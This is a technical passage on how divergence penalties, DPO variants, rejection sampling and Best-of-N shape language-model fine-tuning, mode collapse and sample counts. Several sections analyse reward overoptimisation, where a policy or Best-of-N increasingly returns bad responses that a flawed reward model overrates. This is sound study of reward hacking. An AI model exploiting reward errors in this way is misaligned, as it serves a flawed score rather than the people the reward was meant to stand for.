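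| Good responses from π_ref | χ²(π‖π_ref) | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) | TV(π, π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 50% | 61.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 100% |

With the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), the ideal version of the worst model gives a good response more than half the time. In the hyperbolic formula, λ must exceed the top reward of 1, so the ratio for a bad response, β/λ, is below β. All bad responses together therefore get less than β of the probability, and good responses get more than 1 − β, however rare they were under the reference policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) notes that this optimum can even put probability on high-reward responses that the reference policy never gives.

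The order of the gaps changes too. Measured by forward KL, KL(π*‖π_ref), the gap is 3.08 for the worst model and 0.03 for the model that is right 90% of the time. With the tilted policy as the ideal, they were 0.012 and 0.066.

This seems to favour KL(π_ref‖π) for defining the ideal policy, but only if the reward is accurate. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. The tilted policy raises its probability to about nine in a million, while the policy optimal under the KL(π_ref‖π) penalty gives that response more than half the time.

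The flawed reward model from the previous section shows the same difference. In that example, π_ref gives good responses 10% of the time, ordinary bad ones 89% and overrated bad ones 1%, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. For each penalty, the table shows the β that produces the most good responses.

| Penalty | Best β | Good responses | Overrated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ²(π‖π_ref) | 0.06 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
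| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.446 | 34.6% | 32.7% |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 1.92 | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| TV(π, π_ref) | any above 2 | 10% | 1% |

Chi-squared does best because the ratio of the ideal policy to the reference policy grows only in proportion to the reward. It also works with a poorly chosen β, since any value between about 0.008 and 0.18 gives more good responses than the KL penalty does at its best β. Total variation can at best match the reference policy, because it moves probability to the overrated response.

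If the rare response with a score of 2 were really twice as good, chi-squared's caution would be a drawback. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a rare response is excellent or overrated, so the choice of penalty depends partly on how far they trust the reward model on unusual text.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, where quality falls because a model exploits errors in a learned reward. They propose a chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref indicates how well a reward model trained on responses from π_ref will transfer to π.

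Their generator is ½(t − 1)², half the one used here, so their β is twice the corresponding value above. With their β, if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, this penalty keeps every ratio at or below 1 + R_max/β, while the KL penalty can allow ratios up to exp(R_max/β). When R_max/β is 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

DPO, described in the previous section, recovers each response's reward from its density ratio. Wang and colleagues' condition for this is that f′ has no finite value at zero, which guarantees a positive ratio for every response with positive probability under π_ref. Chi-squared fails this condition, so two bad responses can both have a ratio of 0, and the ratios then can't be used to tell which has the lower reward.

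Huang, Zhan and colleagues solve this by adding a KL term. The combined generator ½(t − 1)² + t log t has the slope t + log t, so their algorithm is DPO with log w replaced by w + log w, plus a limit on how much this quantity can differ between two responses. The logarithm dominates for small ratios and keeps them above zero, while the linear term dominates for large ones. For example, with β = 1, a reward difference of 5 between two responses and a ratio of 0.5 for the rejected one, DPO raises the preferred response's ratio to 74, while the new algorithm raises it to about 3.5.

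The main theorem bounds the regret against any comparator policy π*. Up to constant factors and a logarithm of the number of candidate policies, the regret is at most

V · exp(2R_max) · √(C/n), where C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref).

Here n is the number of labelled pairs and V limits the range of the model's implied rewards. The chi-squared gap between the ideal and reference policies determines how much preference data the algorithm needs. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

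In practice the theorem is more useful as qualitative guidance than as a numerical bound. With R_max = 5, the factor exp(2R_max) is about 22,000, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. The best β depends on C, which is unknown in advance, and choosing β without knowing C replaces C with C² in the bound. The experiments cover one task, summarising Reddit posts.

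### Experiments with the loss

Go and colleagues' method, f-DPG, trains a model π towards a fixed target p by minimising a divergence D_f(π‖p). The formula for the gradient shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)), which, unlike an ordinary reward, changes as the model changes. The table gives this reward for a text that the target produces 1,000 times as often as the model does, and for the reverse case. The table leaves out constants, which do not affect training on average.

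| Loss | Reward for a text | Target 1,000 times higher | Target 1,000 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖π) | p/π | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| KL(π‖p) | log(p/π) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| JS(π, p) | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 6.2 | −0.69 |
| TV(π, p) | ½ or −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two KL rows fit the earlier finding that minimising KL(π‖p) favours quality and minimising KL(p‖π) favours variety. Total variation ignores the size of the ratio, which protects training from extreme samples but creates noise when the model is already near the target, because even tiny differences count for half a point. Total variation trained badly in a task meant to make GPT-2 write as respectfully about Muslims as about Christians, because the starting model was already close to the target.

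Jensen-Shannon offered one of the best compromises between quality and variety in every comparison Go and colleagues plotted. On the sentiment task, the ranking of the losses stayed the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Go and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on the rule of thumb that KL(π‖p) seeks modes and KL(p‖π) covers them. A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one common way of answering a question. The network in the main experiments may have been unable to represent the target, so in this experiment the target was itself a model with the same architecture. With the loss KL(π‖p), variety fell sharply early in training, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This loss therefore does not have to lose modes if the network is flexible enough and trains for long enough. The model trained with KL(p‖π) still ended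 further from the target than those trained with the other losses.

### Experiments with the penalty

Wang and colleagues' method, f-DPO, changes the penalty. From the general optimum, the reward is β · f′(w) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training loss for each preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂:

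−log σ(β · f′(w(y₁)) − β · f′(w(y₂))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

They trained Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt to measure variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that do not repeat, so a higher value means more varied text.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
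|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The α-divergences form a family between the two KL penalties, with α = 0 at KL(π‖π_ref) and α = 1 at KL(π_ref‖π). In the table, the model trained with KL(π_ref‖π) is more varied, but this may be because training changed it less, not because the penalty protects variety. Its accuracy is 54.3%, and guessing would score about 50% because the data consist of pairs, so it has learned little about people's preferences. Separating the two explanations would require comparing penalties at equal accuracy, with β tuned for each. The Jensen-Shannon row is better evidence, although its gain in variety is small.

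*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loss to the image generator Stable Diffusion V1.5 and finds that Jensen-Shannon gives the best balance of preference scores and variety. It also compares the loss's gradients for the two images in a pair. The size of the gradient with respect to each ratio w is proportional to f″(w). If the preferred image has a ratio of 2 and the rejected one a ratio of 0.5, the gradient for the rejected image is 4 times as large with KL(π‖π_ref), 8 times with Jensen-Shannon and 16 times with KL(π_ref‖π). The last penalty therefore teaches a model mainly to avoid rejected outputs. Part of this effect comes from taking the gradient with respect to the ratio itself. With respect to the logarithm of the ratio, the two gradients are equal in size with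 KL(π‖π_ref), and the rejected image's gradient is 4 times as large with KL(π_ref‖π).

The link between rewards and ratios also lets developers combine models at inference time. Suppose they have trained separate models for helpfulness and safety with the same penalty and the same β. Adding the models' values of f′(w), weighted by the importance of each goal, gives the reward for the combined goal, up to a constant. Applying the inverse of f′ then gives the combined optimum. With KL(π‖π_ref), this means raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Shi and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model and four penalties, this generally gave a better trade-off than averaging the models' parameters.

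### Whether the KL penalty causes mode collapse

Reinforcement learning often makes language models' outputs less varied, and many papers attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* lists this as a reason to try other penalties. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the reinforcement-learning method GRPO concentrates on a single solution because of the loss KL(π‖p), and proposes training that approximates KL(p‖π) instead.

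GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that this reasoning applies to penalties. The rule of thumb comes from fitting simple distributions to complicated ones. When a single bell curve approximates a target with two peaks, minimising KL(π‖p) fits one peak, while minimising KL(p‖π) spreads the curve over both. A flexible distribution can match both peaks with either loss. They therefore ask whether the target of KL-regularised training has several peaks.

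Under the tilted policy, the ratio of two responses' probabilities is their ratio under π_ref multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response about 10⁴³ times more likely if π_ref assigns both the same probability. Even a perfectly trained model would then give only one answer.

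The penalty KL(π_ref‖π) also concentrates probability when β is small, though much more slowly. Suppose π_ref gives two responses half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The optimal policy gives the slightly worse one with these probabilities:

| β | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

The two penalties almost agree at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.001 both optima nearly always give the same response. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. But at β = 0.01 the direction changes the probability by a factor of about a thousand, and a response with a 5% chance turns up when people ask repeatedly. A revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the type of penalty a larger role, listing it among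 the factors that determine the target.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse by showing that the optimum gives every response a positive probability whenever π_ref does. Theorems like this don't contradict the diagnosis, because they don't guarantee that users will see varied responses. A positive probability can be extremely small, such as 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

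The KL-regularised optimum can also have several peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which this optimum is exactly a mixture of two bell curves. The same construction works for any target p that gives positive probability only to responses that π_ref can give. If r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)), the tilted policy π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals p(y). Whether the optimum has several peaks therefore depends on the reward, β and π_ref together.

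### Equal rewards

Training on mathematics or code often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The optimal policy then has the same density ratio to π_ref on all correct answers, so it produces them in the same proportions as π_ref does. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, because no value of β can make an unusual correct answer more common relative to a typical one.

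This argument does not explain why a trained model would lose variety among its correct answers. The optimum is the reference policy with its wrong answers made rarer, so its correct answers are exactly as varied as they were before training. Any loss of variety must have another cause. One possible cause is the course of training, since Go and colleagues found that the loss KL(π‖p) temporarily reduced variety even when the network could represent the target. Another is a penalty too weak to matter in practice. Without any penalty, every mixture of correct answers has the same average reward, so if random sampling makes the model favour one of them, nothing in the objective corrects this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing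 that goal. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes earn less.

The diagnosis in *Beyond Mode Collapse* has a further difficulty. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that implementations of GRPO may have estimated the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) by accident, although their developers meant to use KL(π‖π_ref). If so, the training loss is no longer a KL divergence to a fixed target. The general optimum shows what replaces it. For a strictly convex f and an optimum that gives every response some probability, a policy with ratios v falls short of the best possible objective by

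β times the average under π_ref of f(v) − f(w) − f′(w) · (v − w).

For f(t) = t log t, this is β · KL(π‖π*), the identity of the previous section. For f(t) = −log t, it is β times the average under π_ref of ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ(y) = π(y)/π*(y), whereas KL(π*‖π) is the average of −log ρ under π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove more generally that training with this penalty does not follow the gradient of KL(h‖π) for any fixed target h.

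### Choosing a more varied target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the divergence. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks a threshold τ for a good response and one typical good response z. It leaves rewards below τ unchanged and replaces the reward of every good response y by

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The added term raises the reward for good responses that π_ref rarely produces. It cancels π_ref(y) in the tilted policy, so every good response gets the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved the variety and quality of outputs from language models and molecule-design models, and that it worked with either KL penalty.

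The drawback is that the optimum no longer uses the reference policy to choose among good responses. In the three-response example with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the clear and muddled answers each get 46% of the probability, although the clear one has twice the reward. The problem could be worse for long answers. A correct proof has far more clumsy versions than elegant ones, so a policy that treats them equally would mostly write clumsy proofs. An equal distribution is a sensible ideal if the reward captures everything that makes one good response better than another. Otherwise, this target discards information about quality in the proportions of π_ref.

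## How the gap sets the number of samples needed

An inference-time method can return only responses drawn from the reference policy, so it generally needs more draws when the gap is larger. To isolate this effect, we assume that the reward is perfect and that we can compute the density ratio w(y) of every response we draw. How many draws from π_ref do we then need to return one response distributed nearly as π*?

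### Rejection sampling

The classical answer is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number M at least as large as the largest density ratio.
2. Draw a response y from π_ref.
3. Return y with probability w(y)/M.
4. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 2.

The probability that one round draws y and accepts it is π_ref(y) · w(y)/M = π*(y)/M. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance rate of 1/M per round. Dividing π*(y)/M by this rate gives π*(y), so an accepted response has exactly the distribution π*. The procedure takes M rounds on average, and the chance that N rounds all fail is (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most exp(−N/M).

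The largest density ratio therefore sets the average number of draws needed. The bland model from the earlier example gives an excellent response 1% of the time, while the ideal policy gives one 19.9% of the time. The bland model's largest ratio is 19.9, so the procedure accepts every excellent response but only 4% of the adequate ones, and needs about 20 draws on average. The harmful model gives a harmful response 19% of the time, but its largest ratio is only 1.31, so it needs an average of 1.31 draws. The harmful model is much further from the ideal by reverse KL, yet correcting it by sampling takes far fewer draws. This is because a bad response can be discarded after one draw, while a good response that the model rarely gives may take many draws to appear.

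For the tilted policy, we can run the procedure without computing the normalising sum Z. If no reward exceeds R_max, we can set M = exp(R_max/β)/Z, and the acceptance probability w(y)/M becomes exp((r*(y) − R_max)/β). In the binary example with β = 0.455, this rule matches the judge's in the Bayesian reading, and it takes five draws on average.

### A cutoff on the density ratio

A single response can make the largest ratio very large if the reference policy gives it far less probability than the ideal policy does. We can use fewer draws by choosing M below the largest ratio and accepting some error. We then lower every ratio above M to M and move the removed probability to responses whose ratios are still below M. When M is at least 1, those responses can always take all of it without their ratios exceeding M.

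The lost probability is E_M(π*‖π_ref). The capped policy is therefore at a total variation of exactly E_M from π*, and rejection sampling produces it with M draws on average. For the bland model:

| Cutoff M | Excellent responses from the capped policy | Total variation from π* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.149 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.099 |
| 15 | 15% | 0.049 |
| 19.9 | 19.9% | 0 |

*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) uses a cruder cutoff that discards every response with a ratio above M. On the bland model with M = 15, this method would never return an excellent response and would have an error of 0.199. Sriraman and Block use the capped policy in their analysis.

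### The E_M-divergence as a sample count

A method that draws N responses from π_ref and returns one of them cannot return any response more than N times as often as π_ref does, however it chooses among them. It can return a response from a set S only if at least one draw falls in S, and the chance of that is at most N · π_ref(S).

Now let S be the set of responses whose ratio exceeds N. The ideal policy gives a response in S with probability π*(S), and the method does so with probability at most N · π_ref(S). The difference, π*(S) − N · π_ref(S), is E_N(π*‖π_ref), so the method's total variation from π* is at least E_N. Block and Polyanskiy prove both steps. Together with rejection sampling from the capped policy, they give, for every cutoff M ≥ 1,

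E_N(π*‖π_ref) ≤ smallest possible error with N draws ≤ E_M(π*‖π_ref) + exp(−N/M).

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least as many draws as the value of M at which E_M falls to ε. By the upper bound, a few times that many draws are enough for a slightly larger error.

For the bland model, E_M = 0.199 − 0.01M for cutoffs between 1 and 19.9. This reaches 0.05 at M = 14.9, so at least 15 draws are necessary. The upper bound is 60 draws, but this example is small enough to compute the exact number, which is 17. An excellent response appears among 17 draws 15.7% of the time, so a rule that returns one whenever it appears has an error of 0.042. With 16 draws, the error is at least 0.0505.

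### Bounds from other divergences

The full curve of E_M is rarely known, so theorists bound it with a single divergence:

E_M(π*‖π_ref) ≤ M · D_f(π*‖π_ref)/f(M), for M > 1.

The proof needs a generator with zero slope at 1, which is never negative. For t above 1, the ratio f(t)/t cannot fall as t grows. To see this, replace f by zero below 1. The new function is still convex and passes through the origin, so f(t)/t is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on its graph, and convexity prevents that slope from falling. Whenever w > M, it follows that f(w)/w ≥ f(M)/M, or w ≤ M · f(w)/f(M). Averaging under π_ref over the responses with w > M gives

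E_M ≤ average of w where w > M ≤ (M/f(M)) · average of f(w) = M · D_f/f(M).

The first inequality drops the "− M" from the excess w − M, which makes the bound much looser. Keeping it gives the sharper bound E_M ≤ D_f · max (t − M)/f(t), with the maximum taken over t > M. For chi-squared this equals χ²/(4(M − 1)). For forward KL it equals KL/log t, where t solves M = (t − 1)/log t.

The table shows the threshold at which each bound guarantees that E_M is at most 0.05 for the bland model. The exact threshold is 14.9.

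| Divergence | Value | Threshold from M · D_f/f(M) | Threshold from the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, χ²(π*‖π_ref) | 3.61 | 74 | 19 |
| Forward KL, KL(π*‖π_ref) | 0.425 | 13,500 | 583 |

Block and Polyanskiy's main theorem gives a number of draws directly. An error of ε is achievable if N is at least 2 and

N ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) · log(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹(4 · D_f(π*‖π_ref)/ε).

For chi-squared, (f′)⁻¹(u) is 1 + u/2, and for forward KL it is exp(u). Applied literally to the bland model, the theorem gives a sufficient number of draws of about 1,130 using chi-squared and about 5 × 10¹⁵ using forward KL, although the task takes only 17. Its constants are too loose for practical planning, so it is more useful for showing how the number of draws grows, which is roughly in proportion to χ²/ε for chi-squared and exponentially in KL/ε for forward KL. Halving the error therefore roughly doubles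 the sufficient number for chi-squared but squares it for forward KL.

The exponential growth cannot be avoided in general. Block and Polyanskiy show that for any error ε up to 1/4 and any sufficiently large D, some pair of distributions with a divergence of at most D needs at least ½ · (f′)⁻¹(D/(2ε)) draws. They also show that when f′ is bounded, the error for some pairs with a finite divergence stays above a fixed positive level however many draws the method takes. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon all have a bounded f′, because their penalty for neglecting good responses is finite.

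### What forward KL says about difficulty

Three reference policies with almost the same forward KL can need very different numbers of draws:

| Reference policy | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Draws for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an unacceptable response 34.6% of the time; the ideal policy is π_ref conditioned on acceptable responses | 0.425 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Bland model | 0.425 | 3.61 | 17 |
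| Gives one response once in 50,000 tries that the ideal policy gives 6% of the time | 0.422 | 180 | 503 |

A response that is 3,000 times less likely under π_ref than under π* adds only about 8 times its π* probability to the forward KL, because forward KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The number of samples needed depends on the ratio itself, as chi-squared does, and here the number of samples and chi-squared rise together.

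Forward KL gives a lower limit on the number of draws needed to reproduce π* exactly. With N draws, no method can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of N, so the average log-ratio of the method's output is at most log N. Matching π* exactly therefore takes at least exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) draws.

The same exponential appears in importance sampling, which estimates an average under π* without producing a response from it. To estimate the average of some score h, we draw n responses from π_ref and compute

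(1/n) · Σ h(y_i) · w(y_i).

The weights w correct for the fact that the responses came from the wrong policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) draws are both necessary and sufficient for a good estimate in fairly general conditions. More precisely, if L is the forward KL and n = exp(L + t), the average error is at most

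‖h‖ · (exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)),

where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h under π* and P is the probability under π*. With exp(L − t) draws, the estimate fails even for the constant score h = 1, unless log w is often far below L. The result is therefore useful when log w stays close to its average, which is the forward KL.

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue against using the variance of the estimate, which for a constant score is χ²(π*‖π_ref)/n, to choose the number of draws. We can adapt their binomial example to text. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between two words, the reference policy picks each word half the time, and the ideal policy picks the first word 70% of the time. Forward KL is then 8.23, which suggests about 3,700 draws, while 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million.

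But 3,700 is only a rough guide, because log w has a standard deviation of 3.9 under π*, a factor of about 50 in either direction. It is also far too low for returning a single response. With 3,700 draws, no selection method can have an error below E_N = 0.40, and an error of 0.05 takes at least 930,000 draws.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) explain the discrepancy in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They show that, over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to the right value if and only if w(Y)/n tends to zero in probability, where n is the number of draws and w(Y) is the density ratio of a response Y drawn from the target distribution. The number of draws must therefore grow faster than the density ratios of almost all the target's responses, including those well above the typical one. If fluctuations in log w can be arbitrarily large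 relative to their typical size, log n must exceed the KL divergence by much more than a typical fluctuation.

The quantity exp(KL) estimates the number of draws needed for a typical response from the ideal policy π*, but the number needed to meet a strict error requirement depends on the tail of the ratio w. The two numbers agree up to a modest factor when w is the same for every response that π* gives. This happens when π* is the reference policy conditioned on acceptable responses. The forward KL is then log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy gives an acceptable response.

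### The chance of a good response

Matching a whole distribution is often more than a user needs, since one good response may be enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, start from this weaker goal. Each response is either good or bad, and they assume that the reference policy gives a good one with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. They compare π_ref to a weak learner, a term from machine learning for a model that is only moderately reliable but that a procedure can turn into a strong one. All N draws are bad with probability at most (1 − γ)^N ≤ exp(−γN), so

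N ≥ (1/γ) · log(1/ε)

draws include a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this gives 300 draws.

The condition has to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose a model gives a good response half the time on nine prompts in ten, but only once in ten thousand tries on the tenth. Its average rate of good responses is 45%. With 100 draws per prompt, it almost always produces at least one good response on each of the first nine, but does so only about 1% of the time on the tenth.

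The method must also recognise a good response among the draws. Hanneke and colleagues learn from labelled examples how to compare two responses, rather than assuming a perfect reward, and then run a tournament among the draws. They prove that this is possible exactly when the set of candidate reward functions has a finite "alignment dimension", a measure of how many independent choices between two responses those functions can decide in every possible combination.

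A result from Beh and colleagues links γ to forward KL. If a policy gives only good responses and its KL divergence from π_ref is K, then π_ref gives a good response with probability at least exp(−K). This also follows from the identity that Lee and colleagues use for acceptable responses. So exp(K) · log(1/ε) draws are enough to include a good response with probability at least 1 − ε, however uneven the density ratios are. A small forward KL can therefore ensure that a good response is likely to turn up, even where it gives only a weak guarantee about matching the distribution.

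Aiming for quality alone doesn't always reduce the number of samples needed. Sriraman and Block measure quality by the win rate, the probability that a response beats one drawn from π_ref, counting a tie as half a win. They prove that even when the reward is perfect and E_M(π*‖π_ref) is zero, some cases need about M samples to come close to the win rate of π*.

Suppose π_ref gives a good response once in M tries and π* always gives one. A good response has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M) and a bad one has a win rate of ½ − 1/(2M), so returning a bad response lowers the win rate by ½. To keep the average drop in win rate below δ, the method must return a good response with probability at least 1 − 2δ. N draws from π_ref include a good response with probability at most N/M, so the method needs at least (1 − 2δ)M draws.

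### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs only the reward, not the density ratio that rejection sampling requires. With a perfect reward, no other rule can return a better response from the same N draws, so Best-of-N does at least as well as rejection sampling from the capped policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, its average reward is therefore at most R_max · (E_M + exp(−N/M)) below that of π*, for any cutoff M ≥ 1. Sriraman and Block use this argument for the win rate. With a faulty reward, extra draws can make the result worse.

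Best-of-N is not designed to match the distribution of π*. On the bland model, Best-of-22 gives an excellent response 19.8% of the time and is within 0.002 of π* in total variation. Best-of-299 gives an excellent response 95% of the time, but its total variation distance from π* is 0.75. If the ideal policy is a particular mixture of responses, N has to be tuned to match it, just as β does.

Many papers describe how far Best-of-N moves from the reference policy with the formula

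KL(Best-of-N‖π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence can be derived by ranking responses by reward. If no two responses have the same reward and each one is very unlikely, the rank u of a draw, measured as a fraction from the bottom, is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks has density N · u^(N−1), and the average of log u under this density is −1/N. The KL divergence is therefore log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N).

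Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. A response with probability 0.3 covers a range of ranks, so going from ranks to responses merges outcomes, and by the data-processing inequality this cannot increase the divergence. In their example, a model gives two responses half the time each, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at N = 100.

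The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For long answers with probabilities below one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 at N = 1,000. When N draws usually include the model's best response several times, the error grows roughly like the logarithm of the expected number of copies.

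This accuracy depends on their assumption that every response has a different reward. Pass-or-fail grading violates that assumption, even when each response is extremely unlikely. If 10% of responses pass and Best-of-N picks at random among those that do, its KL divergence cannot exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30 for any N.

### When Best-of-N approximates the tilted policy

With two reward values, Best-of-N is exactly a tilted policy, as noted earlier. The density of the highest rank extends this to many values. When each response is very unlikely, Best-of-N multiplies π_ref by a factor proportional to u^(N−1), which equals exp((N − 1) · log u). It is therefore the tilted policy for the reward log u with β = 1/(N − 1). If the original reward r is a linear function of log u, Best-of-N is also a tilted policy for r. If r is only approximately linear in log u among the responses that Best-of-N usually returns,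 Best-of-N is close to a tilted policy for r.

Normally distributed rewards do not satisfy this condition, but Best-of-N still gets almost as much reward as the tilted policy with the same KL divergence. The table lists both reward gains in standard deviations of the reward under π_ref, assuming that each individual response is very unlikely.

| N | KL(Best-of-N‖π_ref) | Win rate against π_ref | Reward gain, Best-of-N | Reward gain, tilted policy |
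|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The win rate is N/(N + 1), because another draw from π_ref is equally likely to rank anywhere among the N + 1 responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general and conclude that N below 1,000 can give very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. They also cite later work by Yang and colleagues showing that Best-of-N's trade-off between reward and KL divergence is asymptotically optimal.

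The total variation distance between Best-of-N and the tilted policy can be large even when their average rewards are almost equal. At N = 100, the rewards of Best-of-N have a standard deviation of 0.43, while those of the tilted policy have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the reference policy's. Best-of-N therefore returns fewer exceptional responses and fewer mediocre ones.

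## What happens when the reward model is wrong

The sample counts above assume that a method can recognise a good response, but in practice it has only the proxy reward r̂.

The flawed reward model from earlier gives a score of 1 to good responses (10% of the total), 0 to ordinary bad ones (89%) and 2 to overrated bad ones (1%). Best-of-N therefore returns an overrated response whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns a good response when it draws at least one good response and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N.

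| Draws N | Average score r̂ | Good responses | Overrated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 39.3% | 4.9% |
| 23 | 1.14 | 72.5% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 1.99 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The average score in the table rises with the number of draws, but the share of good responses peaks at 23 draws. At 500 draws, that share is lower than with a single draw.

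### Carrying an error from one policy to another

Developers can estimate a reward model's error on responses from π_ref, but the error that matters is the one on the responses that the ideal policy or the selection method gives. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the error on a response and ε for its root-mean-square value under π_ref. The average of e under π* equals the average of w · e under π_ref, so

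E_π*[e] − E_π_ref[e] = E_π_ref[(w − 1) · e] ≤ √(E_π_ref[(w − 1)²]) · √(E_π_ref[e²]) = √χ²(π*‖π_ref) · ε.

The inequality holds by Cauchy–Schwarz, since the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. Applying it to −e gives the same limit in the other direction.

For the bland model, with a chi-squared of 3.61 and an error of 0.1, the two averages can differ by up to √3.61 × 0.1 = 0.19. For the harmful model, with a chi-squared of 0.25 and the same error, they can differ by up to 0.05. The bland model's limit is larger because excellent responses make up only 1% of its output. A reward model could misjudge every one of them by almost a full point and still have a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

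The bound compares two averages because an error that is the same for every response does not affect which response wins. It also leads directly to a limit on regret. Suppose a selection method produces a policy π̂ whose average proxy reward is at least that of π*. True reward is the proxy reward minus the error, so the regret is at most E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]. Applying the bound to both policies gives

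regret ≤ ε · [√χ²(π*‖π_ref) + √χ²(π̂‖π_ref)].

The gap between the ideal and reference policies determines the first term. The second depends on how far the selection method moves from π_ref. For Best-of-100 with the flawed reward model, ε is 0.2 and √χ²(π̂‖π_ref) is 6.4, so the error can rise by at most 1.27. It rises by 1.25, which is close to the worst case.

### Best-of-N and chi-squared selection

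Huang and colleagues prove that some dependence on chi-squared is unavoidable. Their coverage coefficient is C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref). For any method, any number of draws, and any achievable C of at least 16, some reward functions make the regret at least ¼ · ε · √C, which is 0.25 when C = 100 and ε = 0.1.

Best-of-N can do worse than this. Its density ratios are at most N, so their average square under π_ref is at most N, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the average size of the error on the responses it returns is at most ε√N. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. The worst case concentrates the error on the highest-scoring responses. If ε is 0.01, for example, the reward model could be wrong by 0.1 on the top 1% of responses, and Best-of-100 would often return one of them. It could instead be wrong by 0.5 on the top one in 2,500, and Best-of-2,500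 would often return one of those.

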